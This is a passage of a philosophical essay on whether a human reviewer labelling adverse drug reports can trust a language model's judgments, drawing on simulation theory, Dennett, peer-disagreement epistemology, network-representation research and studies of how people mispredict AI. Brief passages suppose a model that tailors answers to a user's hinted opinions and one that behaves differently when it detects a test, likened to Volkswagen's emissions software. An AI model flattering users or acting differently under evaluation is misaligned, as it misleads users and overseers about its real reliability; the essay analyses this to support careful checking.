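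Simulation requires little knowledge, but the simulator has to resemble what is being simulated. Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that if he imagined being a suspension bridge in the wind, what he imagined would depend on his knowledge of physics, so he would really be applying a theory. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, who defend simulation, accept this for bridges but reply that one person can simulate another without a theory because their minds are alike in the relevant ways. Frank Jackson answered that the simulator must then assume that people are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. But perhaps the likeness only has to exist, and the simulator doesn't have to assume it. That may explain how people succeed in predicting each other, but the reviewer needs evidence that the model is like her before she can know whether to rely on a simulation of it.

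Heal also limits simulation to rational steps between thoughts. If I know that you want sushi and that you believe you can order it from a certain restaurant, I can work out that you will ring the restaurant. But if I know only that you have taken a certain drug, I can't work out its effect on your mind by imagining that I have taken it too. Some influences on a language model's output may be more like the drug. For example, the reviewer can't simulate the randomness in the model's word choice by thinking about the patient.

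According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulators attribute their own states to the other person by default. Setting those states aside takes effort, so the theory predicts "egocentric" errors. If the reviewer relies on this default and predicts each of the model's labels by asking what her own would be, she will never expect the model to disagree with her. But Elga's definition of a peer depends on who is likely to be right when they disagree.

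### Assuming that the agent is rational

Dennett's own method doesn't require the predictor to resemble the agent. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The intentional stance has four steps:

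1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

The strategy works on people almost all the time, and Dennett thinks it also works on some machines. A chess computer won't take your knight if it "knows" that it would lose a rook by doing so. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that we can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". He holds that such a system is a believer in the fullest sense. That would settle the dispute about machine belief, though he admits his arguments for this view have persuaded few people.

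The stance assumes rationality instead of likeness, and it also requires the predictor to know what the agent wants. Dennett suggests starting with wants such as survival, food and comfort, which don't help with a language model. Suppose the reviewer assumes that her model wants to apply the regulator's definition. She will predict that it labels all 200 reports correctly, and she will be wrong about 80 of them. If she assumes instead that it wants to pick out intense events, she will be right about all 200, but she could only have discovered that goal by studying the model's labels or asking it questions.

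### The same behaviour from different representations

Measures of representational similarity might seem to provide the evidence of likeness that simulation needs. But Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that two networks can behave identically with very different representations, and that the reverse is also possible. They study a simple network with two layers,

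y = W₂W₁x,

where x is a list of numbers describing the input, W₁ is a table of weights that produces the activity of the hidden layer, h = W₁x, and W₂ turns that activity into the output y. Now take any invertible matrix Q, which is a transformation that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. Then

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so every output stays the same. The hidden activity, however, changes from h to Qh, and the distances between items can change with it.

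Suppose one hidden unit records a patient's danger of dying, another records lasting disability, and the output adds the two. Report A scores 3 for danger and 0 for disability, report B scores 0 and 4, and report C scores 0 on both. The distance from C is 3 for A and 4 for B, so A is C's nearest neighbour. A second network multiplies danger by ten in its first layer and divides it by ten in its second. It gives the reports the same ratings, 3, 4 and 0, but A's distance from C is now 30, so B is C's nearest neighbour.

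Braun and colleagues describe every solution that a network of this kind can have. Most of these solutions barely constrain the hidden layer. In one, the hidden activity for a set of items traced the shape of an elephant, although the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy of categories. Two networks can also have identical hidden activity but different second layers, so that one labels a report "serious" and the other does not. When the researchers moved networks at random among equally good solutions that barely constrain the hidden layer, the correlation between the networks' sets of distances rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

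Networks that must keep working despite small random errors in their weights are an exception. They need a solution that keeps both hidden activity and second-layer weights small. All such solutions have the same pattern of similarities, which the training data completely determine. Neither resistance to noise in the input nor accuracy on new data has this effect. Two systems may therefore develop similar representations because training favours solutions that are robust to weight errors, even if the task would allow others.

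The proofs cover only networks far simpler than a language model, but an experiment suggests that more complex networks can also differ in their internal activity while giving the same answers. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its activity on 1,024 of the images until the pattern looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer to any image in the training set. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a pattern, and the network's representations did reflect the task before they were altered. A high similarity score may therefore still be some evidence that two ordinary networks behave alike. The strength of that evidence depends on how the networks were likely to have developed, which the score doesn't measure.

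### Predicting people without being like them

The Centaur model raises the same issue in reverse, because its task is to predict human behaviour. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a foundation model of human cognition. It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, further trained on records of psychological experiments. The records cover more than 10 million trials by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, according to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025). Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the best specialised model for each task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that the further training also seemed to bring the model's internal representations closer to human patterns of behaviour.

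Pirolli reports that the first version of the Centaur paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published 2025 version toned down this claim. He argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also raises concerns about treating a model's success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it shares underlying mechanisms with the human mind.

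The critics only need to show that Centaur's predictions would be just as accurate even if it worked differently from people. An insurer can forecast how many accidents young drivers will have by studying records, without thinking like a young driver. Centaur's developers likewise obtained accurate predictions by training it on a vast record of human choices. In the same way, the reviewer may learn to predict her model well by recording which reports it labels "serious", however little it resembles her.

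Greater ability can also make a system less like us. When people read, they predict the coming words, and these predictions affect how they read, so psychologists have used language models to explain reading behaviour. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that over the last few years models have become better at predicting the next word and worse at explaining how people read. They think this is because the models now predict words much better than any reader can. The models have seen far more text, remember more of it, and keep more of the current passage in memory. To model human reading, Oh and Linzen recommend giving them memories more like ours.

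### How well people predict machines

People seem to use themselves as models even for machines. *Position* (2024), which criticises unscientific claims about AI performance, says that people may interpret an opaque technology through their own experience as humans, and that experts face the same pressure to do so.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is an early large study of how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments, with questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no change in the estimate. When people did change their estimates, they did so in regular ways, and BERT, a small language model,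 could learn to predict when they would.

Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate people's expectations of eight models, then checked whether those expectations matched the models' performance. For a user who relies on a model whenever she is more than 50 per cent confident in it, GPT-4 matched best, scoring 0.569. For a user who requires 99 per cent confidence, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence. However, the eight scores at the 99 per cent threshold were close together, and they depend on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. Individual failures are easier to interpret. Llama-2 correctly tracked which football player was in which position, then got an almost identically worded question wrong. A person who had seen only the first answer would reasonably have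 expected it to get the second right.

Other experiments found related errors. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treated failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that a system was poor overall, and success on a task humans find hard as strong evidence that it was good.

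He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied choices with no single correct answer. In January 2025, 300 people made decisions about risk, delayed payments, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to GPT-4o's average choice. Three of the problems give an idea of the results:

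| Problem | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens to give a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems that people had faced themselves, their average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the betting problem, the average prediction was slightly further from GPT-4o's choice than people's own average choice was. Individuals also projected their own preferences. In most problems, someone whose choice was ten units above average predicted about four units more for the AI. People did the same for a new problem they hadn't decided themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.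 Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

Later that year, He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict the choices of human participants. They projected their own preferences to a similar extent, but their predictions were much more accurate. For example, they expected others to give away 24 of 100 tokens, and the actual average was 20. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups differed in age and other respects, but it fits what Heal and Goldman say about simulation. People seem to have used much the same method to predict both targets, with better results when the target was like them.

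Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, which made its choices in this experiment without writing out any reasoning first. He and colleagues accept that newer models may choose more as people expect. They think individual projection will be harder to remove, because people with different preferences will predict different choices for the same model, and they can't all be right.

Another way to predict a model's behaviour is to ask it what it would do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate, before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks, how likely they were to succeed. All of them were overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models about their behaviour more generally. In one case, researchers asked a model how often it would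 "cave", and then how often "a capable AI assistant" would. It answered 0 per cent both times, which suggests that it was describing AI assistants in general. Even when asked in the most favourable way, models predicted their own behaviour less well than an estimate made without consulting them.

### Predicting a system and trusting it

The reviewer could predict a system's labels perfectly and still have good reason not to trust it. Suppose she acquires a program that labels every report "serious". She can predict all 200 labels without reading the reports, but only 100 are right. Her original model is also perfectly predictable once she knows that it labels reports by severity, and 120 of its labels are right.

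Conversely, a strong system may give a correct answer that nobody could have predicted. A chess program can win with a surprising move. A weaker player who takes the intentional stance can predict that the program will choose a good move, but not which one. Similarly, the reviewer wants a second opinion partly because it might differ from what she expects, and if she could predict every label, she would learn nothing new from reading them.

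Predictability is useful mainly for knowing where a system fails. One system might label 150 of the 200 reports correctly and mislabel the 50 that arrived as scanned handwriting. If the reviewer can predict this, she can label those 50 herself and accept the system's labels on the rest. Another system might label 180 correctly, but if its 20 mistakes follow no pattern, she would have to check all 200 reports to find them.

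Vafa and colleagues express this point in a formula. A model's performance in practice is

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if the model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of the user's questions that are x. The share h depends on f, because people choose what to ask a model according to what they think it can do. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model answers every question that the first can answer, and more. But a user who sees its successes may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks equally many questions on each, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first model, which she uses only for arithmetic, gets none wrong.

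Making an AI system more like its user can even harm her if she overestimates how alike they already are. He and colleagues prove this for a simple model of delegation in which the loss from a decision is the square of its error. Suppose that a user's default choice gives her an average loss of 1, and that gathering more information isn't worthwhile. The system's error would be 2.1, but she expects only half that, 1.05, and so a loss of 1.10. She keeps to her default. Its developers then reduce the error to 1.9. She now expects an error of 0.95 and a loss of 0.90, so she lets the system decide, and her actual loss is 3.61. The improvement leaves her worse off because it leads her to rely on the system too early.

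### Unfamiliar inputs and tests

A forecast based on past behaviour may fail when the circumstances are new. Dennett points out that the design stance predicts only what a system was designed to do. One has to use physics to predict what an alarm clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

Networks have a similar problem with features that never varied in their training data. Suppose that every report used to train two networks concerned an adult. The training would not determine how much weight either network gives to the patient being an infant. The networks could agree on every adult report, with identical hidden activity, and then give opposite labels to the first report about a baby. Braun and colleagues prove that, for two-layer linear networks, hidden activity on the original data gives no information about how well a network will do on a second set of data. The reviewer's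 record of her model's labels has the same limitation, because it covers only the kinds of report she has already received.

The intentional stance looks more promising here, because it predicts behaviour from goals. We can expect a chess program to play well even in a new position. But this assumes that the system remains rational in unfamiliar cases, and Llama-2's failure on a slightly changed question about football is a reason not to take that for granted.

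A system may also behave differently because it detects a test, even without intending to. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. The test results were accurate but did not predict the cars' emissions on the road.

The practice reports that the reviewer writes to check her model might differ from real ones in ways she hasn't noticed, such as being tidier or having no patient numbers. If the model responds to such differences, its performance on practice reports won't predict its performance on real ones, and more practice reports of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Simulation gives her only a rough warning, because she knows that a trainee may be more careful when checked but can't tell by introspection what a language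 model would treat as a sign of a test. She can give the practice reports the same format as real ones and mix them in with the daily work. She can also check by hand a random sample of the labels that the model has already given to real reports. If it makes more mistakes in that sample than on the practice reports, she should base her forecasts on the sample.

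## Whether similarity is a reason to trust

A record of checked labels takes time to collect, and a new model or a new kind of report may not have one. People have the same problem with strangers, and they often rely on similarity instead. They reason that they can probably trust someone who trained where they did or who agrees with them on most things. Philosophers have defended two arguments of this kind. One starts from the trust we all place in our own minds, and the other from agreement on connected questions.

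### From self-trust to trust in others

In *Universal Intellectual Trust* (2012), the philosopher Richard Foley points out that we take many opinions from other people, including strangers, such as where the nearest hospital is and which side of the road people drive on. He holds that trusting ourselves commits us to trusting others.

Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, explains why self-trust is unavoidable. I can check one perception against another, or a memory against what people tell me, but every check uses some faculty of mine. I have no way to test my faculties as a whole from outside them. I rely on them anyway, as confidently as if I had such a test, and this is what she means by self-trust. Her argument for trusting others is one of consistency, as a review of her book on the subject, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, makes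 clear:

1. I trust my own faculties, although I have no independent proof that they are reliable.
2. Other people's faculties are like mine.
3. I should treat like cases alike.
4. So I should give some trust to other people's faculties and to the beliefs they produce.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says that another person's belief always gives me a "prima facie" reason to share it, meaning one that counts unless something defeats it. She accepts that this reason may be easy to defeat, and says it is stronger if the other person formed the belief conscientiously. She compares this default to the presumption of innocence, and contrasts it with expecting strangers to prove their innocence first.

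Foley and Zagzebski disagree about which similarity gives me a reason to trust other people. Foley relies partly on a shared source. He argues that my contemporaries and I got most of our beliefs from the same people, so if I am reliable, they must be too. Zagzebski replies that this doesn't follow, even if 90 per cent of my beliefs came from one group, because the beliefs its members taught me may be more accurate than their beliefs as a whole. For example, 500 of their 1,000 beliefs might be true, but 90 of the 100 they taught me. She relies instead on shared faculties, which Foley also mentions. She argues that I learn by using my own faculties that other people have the same ones, so I have no reason to assume that I am more reliable in general than they are.

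Two people normally have both a shared source and shared faculties, so it hardly matters which likeness supports the trust between them. A language model trained on human writing has the shared source but lacks most of the faculties. Zagzebski's list of faculties includes perception, memory, reason and some of the emotions, and her 2012 book adds a natural desire for truth to what makes other people relevantly like oneself. So the model has at best a small part of the likeness that she accepts as a basis for trust, though it clearly has the one she rejects.

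Her objection to Foley also works in the other direction. The origin of a model's training text doesn't settle whether the model is reliable. Even if the people who wrote the text were mostly right, a model that learned from them may not be, because training it to continue text rewards it for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Later training that rewards correct answers, however, might make the model more reliable than the writers.

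Reasoning may be the same faculty whatever performs it, in which case a model that reasons well is like us in at least that respect. Establishing this similarity would require testing how well the model reasons, because knowing where its training text came from isn't enough.

### Rickety bridges and old schools

Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, argues that the inference from self-trust to trust in others fails even between people. She grants that all normal humans have similar basic equipment, which makes them reliable about everyday matters, such as the obvious properties of things in front of them. But we usually want other people's opinions on harder questions, such as which laptop is the best value, and their reliability on those depends on their training, experience and care. A shared upbringing is better evidence, but it supports trust only in people from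 one's own school or profession.

An agent that is like us can also share our faults. Foley discusses studies in which people commit certain fallacies, and concludes that we can learn to do better. Fricker thinks Foley should worry more that reflection on our methods will cast doubt on them. If it does, it also casts doubt on everyone else who uses them. The model in the invented case confuses "serious" with "severe", as many people do, and would have done better if it had been less like an ordinary speaker of English.

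Fricker also denies that treating like cases alike requires me to trust others as I trust myself. Suppose I am running from a predator, and the only way across a ravine is a rickety bridge. I have to trust the bridge, though I have no evidence that it will hold. Once I am safe, I can consistently refuse to cross other bridges in the same condition. Similarly, I can't do without my own faculties, but I can often do without a stranger's opinion. Papulis (2014), in *From Self-Trust to Other-Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion: the charge of inconsistency applies only if my self-trust is based on reasons. If I trusted my memory because of some feature it has, I would have to trust any other memory with that feature, but trusting it because I have no choice doesn't commit me to trusting other people's.

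Zagzebski would answer that someone who accepts that others are reliable but still relies only on herself must favour her own faculties just because they are hers, and so care more about them than about the truth. This seems right, but it applies only to someone who already accepts that others are reliable. Fricker denies that their likeness to us requires us to accept this.

Zagzebski has a further argument for trusting others, based on observed reliability rather than likeness. Someone who trusts only her own powers will discover, by using them, that certain other people are often right, just as she discovers by perception and induction that the grass will grow. If she trusts her powers, she should trust this result as well. The argument works equally well for a machine, since its reliability can also be observed. If the reviewer finds through her own checks that a model is usually right,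 she can't consistently trust the checks and ignore the model.

Fricker suggests that the best case for a default of trust is partly moral. Other people are capable of knowledge, so perhaps we owe them enough respect to presume that they are right until we learn otherwise. She rejects this too, since respect may be a reason to listen carefully to people but isn't evidence that their beliefs are true. Even if Fricker is wrong about people, a presumption based on respect would be hard to extend to a language model. Almotahari observes that we owe a chatbot no apology for closing the browser tab, which suggests that we don't think we owe it this sort of respect.

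At most, then, the reviewer could start with a slight presumption in the model's favour. Once she finds that it gets 80 of the 200 labels wrong, that presumption is no longer a reason to rely on its labels.

### Agreement on connected questions

Elga makes the other argument from likeness in defending the equal weight view. The view seems to require you to suspend judgment on almost every political or moral question, because some intelligent and well-informed friend is bound to disagree with you. Elga replies that you rarely count such a friend as a peer.

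In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also talked about the existence of souls, about letting some terminally ill infants go without treatment, and about how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks that Beth is wrong about most of these. From her point of view, the argument is:

1. How accurate someone is on connected questions indicates how accurate she will be on the disputed one.
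2. Beth has answered most of the connected questions wrongly.
3. So if Beth and I disagree about abortion, she is more likely than I am to be wrong.

Ann reaches this conclusion without using her reasoning about abortion itself, so she follows the independence principle as Elga understands it. If Beth has been wrong often enough, learning that she disagrees should make Ann more confident. The argument also implies that we should give most weight to people whose views on connected questions are close to our own. Elga applies the same rule to one's past self. Someone who has abruptly lost her religious faith should heavily discount what she used to think about the questions it affected.

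Arithmetic is different, because if you and a friend get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, you can judge her ability from her training and past results, without any opinion on controversial matters. The reviewer's reports are more like the multiplication. The regulator has published a definition, and hospital records show whether a patient was admitted, so the reviewer doesn't need to know whether the model shares her outlook.

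But suppose she asks the model whether a medicine's benefits justify its risks. Her own answer depends on how she weighs a few deaths against relief for many patients, how much risk she thinks patients should be free to accept, and other questions on which thoughtful people disagree. She is in much the same position as Ann, and the model's answers to those questions may be the only evidence she has about its judgment.

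This evidence is harder to interpret when it comes from a model. Beth has a settled outlook, which Ann knows from years of conversation. A model has learned from the writing of people like each of them, and it may be able to produce either outlook. If it adapted its answers to hints about a user's opinions, Ann and Beth would each find that it agreed with her on souls, infants and rights. Both would count it as a peer or better about abortion, and it would tell each of them that she was right. Before relying on agreement, a user would have to ask the connected questions without revealing her own answers.

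### Dismissing people who differ

One objection to Elga's argument is that it lets people listen only to those who already agree with them. Elga replies that everyone should consider opposing *arguments* with an open mind. His view concerns only how much the mere fact of disagreement should change our beliefs. He adds that few people agree with their political or philosophical allies about everything. An ally who disagrees with you slightly on related questions may be almost as likely as you to be right, in which case her disagreement should still change your confidence a good deal.

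This reply doesn't help with people who differ a lot. Elgin objects that if Jack can dismiss Jill's opinion so easily, he has no reason to re-examine his position, seek more evidence or find better ways of assessing it. She was criticising the steadfast view, but the same worry applies to Ann, who keeps her confidence because she doesn't count Beth as a peer.

Elga considers a stronger objection. If Ann sets aside only her views on abortion, she still relies on her views about souls and rights, which Beth also disputes. The objection is that Ann should treat all these questions as one and set aside everything she thinks about it. Elga answers that there would then be no fact about what Ann thinks of Beth's moral judgment. You can set aside what the tabloids say about Jennifer Lopez and still have an opinion of her based on meeting her. But if you try to set aside your belief that the Earth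 exists, there is no fact about how confident you would be that she dated Ben Affleck. Ann's moral views affect so much of her thinking, including her view of what makes someone good at ethics, that she can't separate them from the rest either.

He concludes that the equal weight view gives no definite verdict about the larger disagreement. This seems to give Ann less than she needs, because if she has no basis for rating Beth as her equal, she has no basis for rating her lower either. Other critics argue that unless conciliationists can exclude people like Beth as peers, their view leads to scepticism wherever disagreement is common. But excluding them, these critics say, would leave the view with little guidance to offer on the everyday disagreements that people most want advice on.

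Using agreement as a test can also rank a better judge below a worse one. Suppose that the reviewer in the invented case answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a medicine caused an event, and is right about 80. Two models answer them too:

| Model | Right answers | Agrees with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all 80 that she got right, and on 15 of her 20 mistakes | 95 | 85 |
| Right on all 80 that she got right, and on 5 of her 20 mistakes | 85 | 95 |

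If she judges the models by how often they agree with her, she will prefer the one that makes more mistakes. A model that was right about all 100 would rank last of the three, since it would agree with her on only 80. Agreement is still of some use, because a model that answered at random would agree with her on only about 50, so she could tell it apart from the others. But this works only because she does much better than chance, and on questions like Ann and Beth's, each doubts that the other does much better than chance.

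Standpoint theorists object that the people we would dismiss may be the ones we most need to hear. Feminist standpoint theory, which developed in the late twentieth century partly from Marxist ideas about how the working class sees the world, holds that people's social position affects what they notice and how they interpret it. Nancy Hartsock and others have argued that members of marginalised groups often understand both their own experience and the norms of the dominant group, while members of the dominant group understand only those norms. In one example from this literature, Susan, a Black employee, has noticed a pattern of dismissive and subtly insulting behaviour at work. Her white colleague Bob insists that the workplace has no racial bias and that she is misinterpreting what happened. If they disagree about each incident, Bob can use Elga's argument to discount what she says about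 the pattern. On the standpoint view, he should instead give her opinion more weight than his own.

A model trained on human writing has no social position, but it has learned from what people in many positions wrote. Some standpoint theorists think that people with different experiences can be peers if they draw on a shared pool of evidence. For example, someone who has never given birth can learn about childbirth from people who have. A model might draw on such a pool too, but testimony that others systematically discount doesn't properly enter it, and the training text may contain little from people who seldom publish. A model could therefore agree with most of what Bob has read and overlook the same things he does.

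Elga's defenders can reply that Bob needs *some* common ground with Susan to judge whether she is reliable. If he sets aside everything he believes about his workplace, he has no more reason to trust her than to distrust her. This is correct, but the common ground doesn't have to include any opinion about racial bias. Bob and Susan can agree that she was present when the remarks were made to her and he wasn't, or that she has correctly predicted how certain colleagues would behave. Those facts support trusting her because they concern her evidence and her accuracy, and they would do so just as much if she and Bob had nothing else in common.

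### Naming the relevant respect

Both arguments depend on our knowing which similarities matter. Nelson Goodman complained that similarity is empty until someone says in what respect things are similar, because any two things are alike in some respect. In an example from 1972, he considers luggage at an airport check-in desk. A bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination and owner. So two suitcases that are alike to the bystander may be quite different to the pilot.

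The reviewer and her model have both read the 200 reports and both answer in English, but only the reviewer sleeps. She can't judge from these facts how far to trust the model. She needs to know about similarities that affect whether its labels are correct.

Fricker shows what happens when one tries to name them. It is surely true that if I am reliable, so is anyone sufficiently like me in the respects relevant to reliability. But if the relevant respect is just *being reliable*, this says only that reliable people are reliable, and the comparison with me does no work. To make it informative, I have to find some other features that explain my own success:

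If features F₁, …, Fₙ explain why I am reliable on a question, anyone else who has them is probably reliable on it too.

For example, if I know chemistry because my school taught it well, I have some reason to trust another former pupil about chemistry. But I need evidence that the school taught it well, and the same evidence would support trusting her if I had gone somewhere else. I can trust my doctor because she went to an excellent medical school, even though I couldn't diagnose anything myself. I expect people who have lived in Australia to know about its weather and roads, whether or not I have been there.

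In the invented case, the reviewer labels reports correctly because she compares each one with the regulator's list of outcomes. A model whose labels depend on the same outcomes is therefore like her in a relevant way, and she can test for this by deleting a hospital admission from a report and seeing whether the label changes. But the result is valuable because hospital admission is part of the *regulator's* definition. If she had been using the wrong definition, a model that matched her would have been wrong too.

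### Learning from AlphaZero

A judge can be reliable without sharing any background with us, as DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero shows. It learned by playing against itself, starting from only the rules and using no human games, so neither Foley's shared source nor Zagzebski's shared faculties could justify trusting its moves. People trust them because AlphaZero plays better than any human.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether people could also learn from how AlphaZero represents the game. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it selected from weaker alternatives, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept only the concepts that were both *teachable* and *new*. A concept was teachable if another network chose moves more like AlphaZero's after training on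 positions that illustrated the concept. It was new if patterns in AlphaZero's games captured it better than patterns in human games did.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated some of the concepts. They then studied positions with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. The researchers did not define the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from the moves. All four did better in the last round than in the first.

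The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The researchers had also discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show that people could grasp everything AlphaZero represents. But it is evidence against the idea that a judge must already be like us before we can trust it or learn from it. The grandmasters had good reason to study AlphaZero's moves before they understood them, and afterwards their choices were somewhat more like the program's. This is a modest example of what Cappelen and Dever call integration, in which people learn an alien category and add it to their own.

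The example depends on two features of chess that many questions lack. The players and the program used the same rules and the same definition of winning, so they were answering the same question. Anyone can also see who won. When Ann and Beth argue about abortion, there is no result that both would accept as showing who was right. People are most tempted to rely on similarity in cases like this, where they also have the fewest ways to find out whether doing so has led them to a mistake.

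### A weaker role for likeness

Similarity can still matter despite these objections, though less. Shared concepts help a person understand and check an answer, and similarity in a relevant respect is weak evidence of reliability when there is no track record.

Suppose two new models in the invented case are each right about 190 of the 200 reports. When one labels a report "serious", it adds that the hospital admitted the patient on the second day. The other refers to a combination of features that has no name in medicine. The reviewer has equally good reason to expect either label to be correct. But she can look up the admission, and if it didn't happen, she has caught one of the model's ten mistakes. To check the other model's label, she has to assess the whole report again.

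She can do this even if the reason the model prints isn't what produced its label, because the event is serious if the patient was admitted. She does need the reason to use a concept she has, so that she knows what to look for in the file. The grandmasters' experience suggests that, with study, she might learn an unfamiliar concept well enough to check it too.

Similarity can also give her a little more reason to trust a model before she has checked anything. Suppose she thinks a new model is equally likely to be good (it labels 90 per cent of reports correctly) or poor (it labels 60 per cent correctly). She then learns that its labels respond to hospital admissions, as hers do. If a good model is one and a half times as likely as a poor one to have this feature, her odds that the new model is good rise from 1:1 to 3:2, which raises the probability from 50 to 60 per cent.

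Now she checks 20 labels chosen at random, and 12 are right. A good model is much less likely than a poor one to do so badly. The ratio of the two probabilities is

(0.9¹² × 0.1⁸) / (0.6¹² × 0.4⁸) ≈ 0.002,

so her odds fall from 3:2 in the model's favour to more than 300:1 against it. If 18 of the 20 had been right, the odds would have risen to about 139:1 in its favour, compared with 92:1 if she had never considered likeness. In either case, 20 checked labels tell her far more than the resemblance did. If she has time to test only one of several new models, the resemblance is a sensible reason to start with that one, but a 60 per cent chance that the model is good wouldn't justify sending its labels to the regulator unchecked.

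## Testing reliability and shared errors

The model is the reviewer's peer in Elga's sense if the two are equally likely to be right when they disagree. She can estimate this by counting how often each is right in those cases, but she can't check the answers against her own labels, because every disagreement would then count as the model's mistake. The independence principle forbids that kind of reasoning. She needs reports whose correct labels someone else has settled without relying on either of them.

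Suppose that, in the invented case, a panel of specialists labels the same 200 reports. The panel works from each patient's full hospital file, applies the regulator's definition, and never sees the reviewer's labels or the model's. The reviewer has added the definition to the model's instructions, so the model no longer confuses "serious" with "severe". Both the reviewer and the model still make mistakes, because some reports are vague and others describe events that may or may not be "medically important". Judged against the panel's labels, each labels 170 reports correctly.

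### Scores and disagreements

Each of them is right about 85 per cent of these reports. For future reports of the same kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200),

or about 80 to 90 per cent, so one of them may really be a few points better than the other.

They disagree about 20 reports, and each is right on ten of them. Equal scores on the same yes-or-no questions always produce an even split, because shared errors lower both scores equally, so each must also make the same number of errors that the other doesn't. This is only weak evidence that the model is the reviewer's peer. With only 20 disagreements, her true chance of being right in one could be from about 30 to 70 per cent. To know it to within ten points, she would need about 100 disagreements, and so about 1,000 reports.

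The result also applies only to the kind of report in the test. Suppose half of the reports concerned adults and half concerned children. The reviewer makes 15 mistakes in each group. The model makes only five about adults, all of which she makes too, but 25 about children, including all 15 of hers. Both would still score 170, but the model would be right in all ten disagreements about adults and she would be right in all ten about children, so they would not be peers about either group. She should decide which groups to compare before she sees the scores. With so few disagreements, some irrelevant feature will probably separate the ones she got right from the ones the model got right, just by chance. In the main case, we assume that she does this and finds no such pattern.

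Current models can be much less accurate on one set of examples than on another, even when the task has the same form. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The three models' average accuracy was 92 per cent on one collection of such pairs, RewardBench, and 71 per cent on another, PKU-SafeRLHF. Someone who had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the second.

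### Calibration

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it is 90 per cent confident in its labels, about 90 per cent of them are correct. In a disagreement, a calibrated judge's confidence helps to show whether the case is one it would usually get right. In the restaurant example, Christensen had to specify that neither diner felt more sure than usual.

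Suppose the model gives 95 per cent confidence to 100 of its labels and 75 per cent to the other 100, and is right about 95 and 75 of them. The reviewer says "85 per cent" every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the model's confidence helps to separate its safer labels from its riskier ones. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the judge gives to an outcome and o is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Here p is the judge's confidence in its own label, and the model scores 0.1175 and the reviewer 0.1275.

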